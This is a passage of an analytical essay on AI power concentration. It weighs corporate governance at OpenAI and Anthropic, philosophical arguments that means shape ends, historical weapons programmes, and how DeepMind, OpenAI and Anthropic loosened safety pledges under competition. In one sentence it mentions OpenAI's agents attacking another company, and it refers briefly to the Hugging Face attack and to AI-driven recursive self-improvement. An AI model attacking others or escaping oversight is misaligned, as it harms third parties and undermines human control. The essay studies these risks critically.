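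OpenAI's safety committee has a more explicit power to stop a release than anything known at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's weakness is the limited independence of the people who hold the power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards of the foundation and the company "virtually identical" at the time of the change. The overlap is no longer complete, since Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote. Still, Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe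 enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule the chief executive to stop it.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have no outside body that elects most of their directors in the public interest. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of those at Alphabet. The objection that Anthropic's founders have too much power therefore applies at least as strongly to these companies.

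Formal powers also depend on people accepting their use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that employees and investors can defeat a decision that the board is entitled to make. It doesn't show how a board would fare if it halted a dangerous model, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had prompted the dismissal. Still, a trust or committee that stopped a profitable release could expect similar pressure, now with far more money at stake.

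Governments can also pressure companies. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War retaliated. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. People disagree about who should have prevailed. A company that can refuse the state checks the state's power, but it is also a private body deciding what an elected government may do.

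### Making power accountable and reversible

For concentrated power to be accountable, people who don't profit from it must be able to see what the holder is doing, forbid some of it, and remove the holder. Present structures only partly provide what each of these requires. Outsiders need access to unreleased models and to records of how the company uses them. Whoever can halt a release needs technical staff who don't report to the chief executive. For removal to work in practice, no executive should control the AI systems that the company or the government depends on to operate.

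Reversibility needs testing in advance. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the human expertise and institutional knowledge they would need to do so. A ministry that has dismissed everyone who knows how to do its work can't switch off its AI, even if the law allows it to. Special powers should also expire unless somebody outside renews them. The founders' share at Anthropic ends when enough founders leave, regardless of how they have used it.

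The opposite policy is to spread AI as widely as possible. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Altman argued in June 2026 that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. Wide access makes a coup harder and lets more people find faults and build defences. It also gives dangerous capabilities to more people who might use them. Suppose a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and one user in a million would try in a given year. With 10,000 users, the chance that somebody tries that year is about 1%, and with 10 million users an attempt is close to certain.

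But power can also be dispersed by letting many independent people inspect a model, question its use or block its release without giving them its weights. Toner generally supports open models because they let people experiment and test without permission, but she wants some precautionary friction before developers release frontier models openly. Her caution makes sense because a developer can widen access to a restricted model a few months later if it turns out to be harmless, but can't recall copies of a dangerous one that people have already downloaded.

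## The claim that means shape which ends are reached

Plans to win first and share power afterwards assume that the winner will still want to share it. An old argument in political thought gives a reason to doubt this. The methods people use to pursue a goal change them, their institutions and their opponents, so they may achieve something other than what they intended.

This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. The claim doesn't depend on the moral objection that some means are wrong whatever they achieve. Someone with no moral objection to torture can still oppose its use because it corrupts the police who use it.

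For a careful AI developer, the causal claim applies mainly to p_s, the term in the break-even condition for the risk from the developer's own system. Founders estimate that risk when the company is new, and years of competing could raise it even if their estimate was right at the time.

### Seeds and trees

In *Brute Force*, a chapter of his 1909 book *Hind Swaraj*, Gandhi compares the means to a seed and the end to a tree. According to *The Political Theory of Gandhi's Hind Swaraj*, he wrote the book because he feared that political violence was coming to dominate the Indian nationalist movement. The chapter is a dialogue in which one speaker argues that the English won voting rights at home by force, so Indians could use force to win what they want. The other speaker, who gives Gandhi's view, replies that similar means would bring Indians only what the English got, a country where everyone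 insists on rights and nobody thinks of duties.

Some of the chapter's examples are weaker than the image of the seed. If a man fights for somebody's watch, buys it or pleads for it, the watch becomes stolen property, his own property or a gift. But he has the same watch each time, so part of the difference lies in what we call it. The story of a robber illustrates cause and effect better. A householder raises an armed band to punish the robber, who gathers other robbers and starts attacking neighbours he had never troubled before. The householder then has to arm the neighbours too, and the fighting grows.

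Gandhi allows someone to hold a child back from a fire because that force serves only the child's interest. A careful developer might claim the same exception, arguing that it competes to protect everyone. But the exception covers only people who gain nothing from using force, and a successful AI company gains a great deal from competing.

Huxley (1937), in *Ends and Means*, made the stronger claim that the means people use determine the kind of ends they get. His main example is the Jacobins, who ruled France by terror in 1793 and 1794 to save the republic. In his account, their dictatorship led to foreign war and reaction at home, which led to military dictatorship, more wars, conscription across Europe and the nationalism of his own day. His order of events is partly wrong, because France declared war on Austria in April 1792, more than a year before the Jacobins took control, and the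 war helped to cause their dictatorship.

Huxley also argued that defending democracy against Fascism "entails inevitably the transformation of democracy into Fascism", because modern war requires absolute central power over a docile people. Britain did centralise power to fight the war, but in July 1945 its voters removed Winston Churchill's government in a free election. Some wartime measures outlasted the war. Rationing continued until 1954 and conscription until 1960, which did real harm, but far less than the transformation Huxley had predicted.

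He explained away cases in which violence seems to have worked by arguing that any progress that follows it comes entirely from the acts of justice and goodwill that make up for it. This makes his claim very hard to refute. West Germany became a democracy after military defeat and occupation, and he could have credited the aid and tolerance that followed. But the Allies could offer those things only because they had won the war.

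Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, made the more defensible claim that because nobody can reliably predict the results of political action, the means people use often matter more to the future than their goals. In the essay's closing pages, reprinted in The New York Review of Books in 2013, she concluded that violence is rational only in pursuit of short-term goals. She thought that riots in 1968 had won real reforms at French universities and at Columbia. But if violence doesn't achieve its goals quickly, she argued, it spreads through political life, and the most probable result is a more violent world. Her point about prediction also applies to peaceful plans, such as a founder's intention to compete for ten years and then use the lead to work on safety, because the intended result is so distant.

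### Judging means by all their results

Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, accepted that means and ends depend on each other, though he is often cast as a defender of any means whatever. In *Their Morals and Ours*, written in exile in 1938, he used Gandhi's image, writing that a crop of wheat needs seeds of wheat. He held that only an end can justify a means, and that revolutionaries may use whatever really leads to the liberation of mankind. He thought this permitted deceiving enemies and, in a civil war, assassinating them, but ruled out lying to the workers, staging false trials and teaching people to worship a leader. Di Basilio, in *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, defends the general approach, arguing that the only alternative is to trust some supposedly infallible moral authority.

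Trotsky had to explain how a revolution made by such means had produced Stalin. He blamed exhaustion. The masses, he argued, had grown tired, lost faith in themselves and let a new aristocracy take over. Huxley blamed the methods, and the history of the Soviet secret police gives his view some support. The Bolsheviks founded it to use against enemies of the revolution in December 1917, before years of civil war had exhausted the country. Under Stalin, its successor hunted Trotsky's followers and in 1940 murdered Trotsky himself. Exhaustion may explain why nobody stopped Stalin, but he already had a secret police to build on.

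In *On Their Morals and Ours*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, but objected that Trotsky hadn't examined the consequences. People use the word "end" both for the result they hope for and for what actually happens. The hoped-for result can't justify anything by itself, so anyone who judges means by results has to look at all the results, including unwanted ones. Trotsky had instead deduced from a supposed law of history that class struggle was the right means. Dewey compared him to a doctor who deduces the only way to health from a law of biology and sees no need to investigate further.

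A founder who deduces that leading the field is the way to safety because AI is inevitable makes the same mistake. By Dewey's standard, the founder has to consider the rivals the company provoked and the changes in its staff, as well as the research it published.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known defence of using dangerous means in his 1919 lecture *Politics as Vocation*. He contrasted people who do what is right and leave the results to God with people who take responsibility for the results they could have foreseen. On the second view, someone who refuses to resist evil by force is responsible if evil wins. Weber called anyone who thinks that only good can come from good, and only evil from evil, a "political infant". The replacement argument follows this ethic of responsibility, since a careful person who stays out of AI development may be responsible for what a reckless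 rival then builds.

But Weber also thought that people who use dangerous means are responsible for how using them changes who they are. He noticed that people often promise the next use of force will be the last, as German officers told their soldiers before every offensive. So an ethic of responsibility doesn't settle whether a careful developer should compete, but it does require the developer to count changes to itself among the foreseeable results of competing.

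Supporters of prefigurative politics try to avoid the problem by having a movement already practise what it seeks. They think a movement for democracy, for example, should run itself democratically. Price (2020), arguing from a related anarchist position in *Our Morals and Theirs*, agrees with Trotsky and Dewey that means and ends depend on each other. But he objects to their hope of winning a free and cooperative society by using the state, which stands over everyone else.

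A causal argument for this approach is that people learn to govern themselves by doing it, not by obeying orders. On this view, an AI developer that wants powerful AI to be publicly accountable could let outsiders inspect and overrule it now, instead of promising to let them after it has won. The drawback is that an open organisation may lose to a secretive one, and a movement that lives up to its ideals but gains no influence leaves the outcome to others.

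### Four ways means can change ends

Gandhi, Huxley and Arendt were writing mainly about violence, and building an AI company isn't violent. Their arguments apply to AI companies only if the mechanisms behind those arguments also operate there. Four of these mechanisms could operate in any organisation that competes for a long time.

One way means can shape ends is by forming habits and skills. Huxley thought that the longer people use violence, the harder they find it to stop, because they come to admire it. A developer that launches a new model every few months becomes very good at launching models but gets almost no practice at holding one back.

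The work also affects who joins and who rises. In *Politics as Vocation*, Weber argues that anyone who wants to impose justice by force needs followers and has to reward them with loot, power or the satisfaction of hatred. What the leader achieves then depends on the followers' motives. Growth alone can produce a milder version of this effect. If 40 of a company's first 50 employees joined for safety, and one in five of the next 1,950 did, the share who joined for safety falls from 80% to about 22%, even if nobody changes their mind.

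An organisation that depends on funders and allies may also have to give up whatever they won't support, even if everyone inside keeps their original values. For example, a developer might want to delay releasing a model but need the revenue to pay for computing power it has already ordered.

Finally, opponents react to the means chosen. In Huxley's example, Britain put tariffs around its empire, partly to become self-sufficient in war, and this increased foreign hostility just when Britain could no longer defy it. The race models discussed earlier describe the same process among AI developers.

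Each mechanism would leave different evidence:

| What changes | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits and skills | People accept risks they once refused, and go on accepting them after the pressure lifts | They return to their old standards when the pressure lifts |
| People attracted and promoted | Those who join and rise care less about the original aim than those who leave | Conduct changes just as much in teams whose members and leaders stayed the same |
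| Dependence on funders and allies | Plans change when funders object, or when money runs short | The organisation repeatedly makes choices that cost its funders dearly |
| Reactions of opponents | Rivals' own records give the organisation's moves as a reason for theirs | Rivals had the same plans and budgets beforehand |

Changed behaviour alone doesn't prove any of this, because organisations also learn. A developer that drops a safeguard after finding it useless hasn't abandoned its purpose. A company is probably learning if its changes sometimes slow it down and sometimes speed it up, but if they nearly always allow it to do what was already profitable, they probably have another cause. This distinction can help in interpreting the AI companies' record, which the next section examines.

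### Why taking power seems right

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) gives another reason to distrust people who seek power to do good. He suggests that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they would rule better than those in charge, because ancestors who believed this and took power had more children. If so, a person's feeling that their taking over would benefit everyone is poor evidence that it would.

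He therefore recommends a rule that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The wording is deliberately paradoxical because, if the rule covered only seizures that *seem* beneficial, people would reply that theirs really was.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky's essay offers no data for it. But the case for a rule depends only on the bias existing, not on what caused it. Suppose a leader has 100 opportunities to seize power, 10 of which would do good. The leader recognises all 10 but also misjudges 30 of the harmful ones as good. If a good seizure does as much good as a harmful one does harm, acting on this judgement does three times as much harm as good, and the leader would do better to refuse every time.

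One objection is that such a rule sometimes forbids necessary action. Taken literally, it would have forbidden the German officers' attempt in July 1944 to kill Hitler and seize control of the government. In the example above, the rule does more harm than good if each good seizure gains more than three times what a bad one loses. Founders who fear human extinction can say that theirs is such a case.

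Yudkowsky accepts part of the objection. He doesn't think such rules are ultimately true, only that untrustworthy minds get better results by following them, and he calls refusing to think about hard cases a dodge. But the bias that makes taking power look beneficial can also make an emergency look exceptional, so letting leaders decide when to break the rule removes much of its value. It would be better if people with nothing to gain decided on exceptions. The German officers had nobody like that to ask, but AI developers can go to legislators, courts and outside evaluators, although these may be slow.

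Starting a company isn't cheating, so the rule doesn't forbid it. The rule applies much more directly to a pivotal act, an idea Yudkowsky himself later put forward. For ordinary founders, the essay supports only the weaker conclusion that they should heavily discount their belief that the world needs them in the lead.

### The bomb project that outlived its reason

The Manhattan Project is the most natural example for critics of AI companies, because many of its scientists joined out of fear of a dangerous rival. Joseph Rotblat, who had helped start Britain's bomb project for this reason, wanted the Allies to have the bomb only to threaten retaliation. He never envisaged using it, even against Germany, as he explained in a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005).

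In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same article, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government account, describes him as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, for moral reasons during the war.

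Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued. It tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Rotblat later listed the reasons other troubled scientists had given for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

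Curiosity and fear for a career fit the thesis well, since work on a bomb had given people reasons to continue that had nothing to do with Germany. The hope of saving lives fits less well, because it was a new argument that someone could have found convincing without being corrupted. According to the historian Stan Norris, in a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), Groves also tried to limit the spread of the news about Germany to keep the scientists working. If so, the people who joined out of fear of Germany depended on an organisation that had an interest in keeping that fear alive.

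Rotblat's doubts may not have been his only reason for leaving, and he was slow to act on them. According to Wellerstein, the biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British partly pushed Rotblat out to simplify a diplomatic dispute about foreign scientists on their team. Rotblat also stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark. In a 1998 interview, he said he had seen soon after arriving that a German bomb was unlikely, but had kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut.

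It's also unclear whether the project's ends changed. The US government was building a weapon during a war, and it never promised to use the bomb only as a deterrent. Some scientists kept their original aims but had no power to act on them. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start the project, and dozens of colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first rejected published surrender terms. The case is therefore better evidence that builders don't control how owners use their work than that the work corrupts the builders' values.

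### A country that gave up its bombs

South Africa built nuclear weapons out of fear and destroyed them when the fear had gone, as President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). The government began the programme in 1974, citing Soviet expansion in southern Africa, and felt the need more strongly when Cuban troops arrived in Angola the next year. It planned seven bombs and completed six. If the country was in serious danger, the government meant to reveal the bombs in confidence to a major power such as the United States, to persuade it to intervene.

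By 1989 there was a ceasefire in Angola, Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk, who became president that year, concluded that the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. His government ordered them destroyed early in 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In September 1993 the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectors, found that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what its pilot plant could have produced. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) calls South Africa the only state that has voluntarily dismantled a nuclear capability it developed itself.

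De Klerk had good reason to present giving up the bombs as statesmanship. South African History Online adds that officials dismantled them in secret and at first hoped never to admit having had them, until international pressure made the secret impossible to keep. Its article *24 March 1993* also describes the weapons as a means of propping up apartheid, which was coming to an end. The outgoing government may have wanted to keep them from its successors. But whatever the motives, the case still counts against the strong version of the thesis, because if means determined ends, a secret weapons programme run by a repressive state should have been one of the hardest things to reverse.

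Several conditions made reversal easier than at Los Alamos. Few people knew about the bombs, so few could organise to save them. The head of government, who had just taken office, controlled the programme directly. Giving up the bombs also brought rewards, including an end to American nuclear sanctions. The enrichment technology and uranium remained useful for reactor fuel and medical isotopes. During the Manhattan Project, the United States was still at war with Japan, and the project's leaders would have gained no comparable reward by stopping.

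### How strong a version survives

The defensible version of the claim is that the longer people pursue a goal by means that bring their own rewards, the less likely they are to stop using them when the original reason has gone. Means don't determine ends, since Britain fought a total war and remained a democracy, and South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. The tendency to continue should be strongest when many people's careers and money depend on the work, when its founders need other people's permission to stop, and when rivals are still competing. Leading AI companies meet all of these conditions, though two historical cases are too few to measure how strong the tendency is.

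They also face a difficulty that Rotblat didn't. He joined because of one fear, which an intelligence report could remove. A developer that competes because others might be reckless will probably never learn that everyone else has become careful. Its original reason for competing can therefore justify competing forever, unless it decides in advance what would make it stop and gives somebody else the power to enforce that decision.

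## What competition has done to safety commitments

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed in advance to a restraint meant to apply once the technology became dangerous. DeepMind's founders made safety terms a condition of selling to Google, OpenAI promised to help a safer rival finish first, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. All three commitments have since ended or lost most of their force. Whether that makes the companies more dangerous than their founders expected depends on why it happened, since a company may also drop a promise because it turned out to be badly designed.

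### DeepMind, 2014 to 2025

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it accepted a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Neither company published the terms or named the board's members. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of such a board.

DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google had little reason to agree, since it owned DeepMind outright and its parent company had recently written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. A group made up mostly of senior Google executives took over ethical oversight.

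In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to move faster. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague explained that countries were now competing globally for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

Competition can explain the merger and the dropped pledge much better than it can explain DeepMind's failed bid for independence. DeepMind's founders had lost the power to enforce their terms when they sold the company to Google, and Google wouldn't give that power back.

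### OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" rival, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival met those criteria. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would build AGI within two years. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

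In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control to raise billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the cap as a safety measure because it would give the company less reason to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

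In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI's supply was growing fast, so this fixed amount would become a smaller share of the total. If the supply grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2%. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Both leaders resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

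OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit. Altman had told employees that May that a cap made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not when there were many good AGI companies. Competition plausibly made investors less willing to accept a cap, since they could put their money into rivals without one. But it also made risky releases more tempting, which strengthened the safety argument for limiting profits.

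OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to the 2024 filing, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects it to the restructuring. The deletion is weaker evidence of a reduced commitment to safety than it looks, because the 2018 charter had already stated the mission in nearly the same words as the new version and dealt with safety separately.

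Dropping the promise to help a rival matters more. OpenAI left it out of the principles it published in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* and *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*. There is a reasonable case for dropping it, because the promise assumed that one careful project would be clearly ahead, and with several developers close together, helping one of them wouldn't end the race. But OpenAI could have rewritten the promise to cover that situation, for instance by offering to stop if the others did. Instead, it removed the promise when Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both become plausible candidates for its help.

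Some of OpenAI's changes favored safety. Its 2025 agreement with California put its directors' safety duties in writing, and by 2026 the company was apparently willing to forgo a mathematical result to save computing power for alignment research.

### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, before a reputation for safety was worth much to customers. It had finished training the model months before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it until March 2023, so it probably gave up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. That is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about safety. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it had started to release Claude "now that the gap between it and the public state of the art ...". Its restraint therefore depended on what rivals had already released, and would weaken as their models improved.

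In the same document, Anthropic gave as a reason for not publishing most of its capability research that it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Some early investors and outsiders had the broader understanding that the company would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version beat GPT-4 on the benchmarks Anthropic published, and critics accused the company of breaking its word.

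The accusation is hard to settle because nobody has produced a written promise. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, reports raising the matter with many Anthropic employees. Many disputed that the company had broken any such promise. But on more than a dozen occasions, employees told the commenter that the Responsible Scaling Policy was different because it really was binding.

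Claude 3 may not have sped up the race much by itself. GPT-4 was a year old, Google had already published comparable results, and OpenAI was surely working on a successor anyway. The release matters more as a step in how Anthropic's strategy changed. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

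### The promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The promise always allowed exceptions for competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every revision, so readers can check whether the changes all went in the same direction.

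| Revision | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Looser | The shorter schedule crowded out better testing |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter | Such AI could outrun the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Looser | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
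| March 2025 | New threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes | Tighter | To clarify when stronger safeguards are necessary |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers don't depend on theft |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Looser | One company's pause could leave the least careful in front |
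| February 2026 | Regular public reports on overall risk, including some unreleased models | Tighter | To show how it decides whether to proceed |

Some changes loosened the rules and others tightened them, which is consistent with honest learning. But the loosening mostly affected rules that could delay a model. The May 2025 revision loosened a security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it covered with that standard. The tightening mostly added measurement and disclosure. The new thresholds could also have caused delays, but Anthropic rewrote one of them before it caused any. As Williams and Freund explain, the company had promised that once a model could fully automate a junior researcher's work, it would make a positive case that it had controlled the risks. In February 2026 it replaced that threshold with a higher one and turned the promise into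 a recommendation for the whole industry.

Under the February text, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, the case the founders most feared.

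### Why Anthropic dropped it

In the policy itself, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research while the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

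Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, instead describes the revision as primarily a correction of design flaws. He began pushing for it in February 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company, but his account is unusually specific and he criticises Anthropic in it.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked well when its goal was demanding but achievable. Making Claude hard to trick into helping with biological weapons needed work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy got them to do it. The next level would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from hackers backed by governments, and its leaders thought that models needing such protection could plausibly arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet that deadline without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.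 Staff responded to this impossible goal with less urgency than they had to the earlier one. The prospect of a pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model needed that protection.

This last problem is serious, because a rule that punishes a company for reporting danger works badly if the company does its own measuring. But Anthropic could also have solved it by keeping the pause requirement and letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky replies that rigid commitments can force a company to do things that make nobody safer, and that the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade the world. A company that paused alone might then seem to have raised a false alarm, while rivals took its staff and investors.

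Karnofsky also maintains that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a main goal of such policies, and that they always had escape clauses. The written record supports him on the escape clauses but is less clear on the goal. In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano argued that Anthropic's policy reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if safeguards came too slowly. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had made a binding commitment.

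Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but later came round to it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and really pause, keep it but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders were harsher, concluding that if Anthropic can't keep such a commitment, nobody should expect other companies to. Williams and Freund also point out that a company that thinks only collective action can solve the problem should press much harder for regulation.

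### What people who left have described

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

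Axios' *Scoop* reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. That makes it harder to dismiss him as self-interested, though he still held OpenAI stock. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried about what pressure would do later. His resignation is therefore much better evidence of how people at Anthropic think than of the company having compromised safety.

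Two senior employees who stayed backed up parts of his account. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", in a statement quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

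Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, left at about the same time and published a longer explanation in November. Zarkesh credits Amodei and the staff with real altruism but sees a problem in how altruistic people reason when they trust themselves. If they think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they come to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty and a safety measure that might end its lead as harmful. Zarkesh's examples include Anthropic dropping its promise to pause and abandoning a plan to stop offering business customers the option of having none of their data stored.

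The letter's most original point is about Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors. Anthropic justifies its speed by arguing that others can't be trusted to lead, so that speed becomes harder to defend if it starts to think better of them. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company, and people who have built their identity around doing good, a reason to keep thinking badly of Altman and OpenAI. Coxon had a similar impression, telling Axios there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

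The break-even condition shows that whether a careful developer should enter can depend on how risky it thinks its rivals are. In the earlier invented example, the careful developer's entry lowers the total risk from 30% to 28%. But if the rival's true risk is 21% instead of 30%, the same entry raises the total from 21% to 22%, and the developer should have stayed out.

An incentive to believe the worst of a rival doesn't make the belief false. OpenAI's agents did attack another company, and people other than Altman's rivals have also distrusted him. The incentive isn't unique to Anthropic either, since OpenAI's founders needed to believe the worst of Google. Zarkesh's argument gives people outside these companies a reason to want independent evidence about which developer is safer, because each developer is a poor judge of the others.

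Zarkesh concludes in the letter that Anthropic's overall effect is hard to defend, because it has pushed the frontier forward, pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on Claude's answers. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's distrust of rivals and of China has made cooperation harder. Still, Zarkesh praises the company's safety research, its work on regulation and its recent steps to slow down, and doesn't ask it to close.

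Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues more generally that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. The agreement between Coxon, Zarkesh and Benton is some evidence, but all three came from the same company within weeks of one another, and Benton wrote partly in response to Coxon. People who leave are also, almost by definition, more critical than those who stay.

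### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build the recursively self-improving AI it warns about, using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. They call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". About 430 people had signed by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*).

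The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who has campaigned for faster AI development. People who disagree that much about the danger can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason, so the signatures show wide distrust of the company more than agreement about how it has affected risk. Some signatories also have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

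The charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is only partly fair. It announced the biggest change publicly, with a long explanation, and recorded the smaller ones in a log that few people read. The signatories also single out Anthropic. They can reasonably reply that it invites the scrutiny by presenting itself as the safe developer, but their statement has no information about other developers, so readers can't use it to judge which is most dangerous.

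### Nathan Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine things Anthropic had recently done that didn't seem to fit its warnings (the list is reproduced by Mowshowitz). Four concern the race: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's lead role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Two concern commitments: the dropped promise to pause, and a separate legal compliance framework that has no binding rules for models used inside the company.

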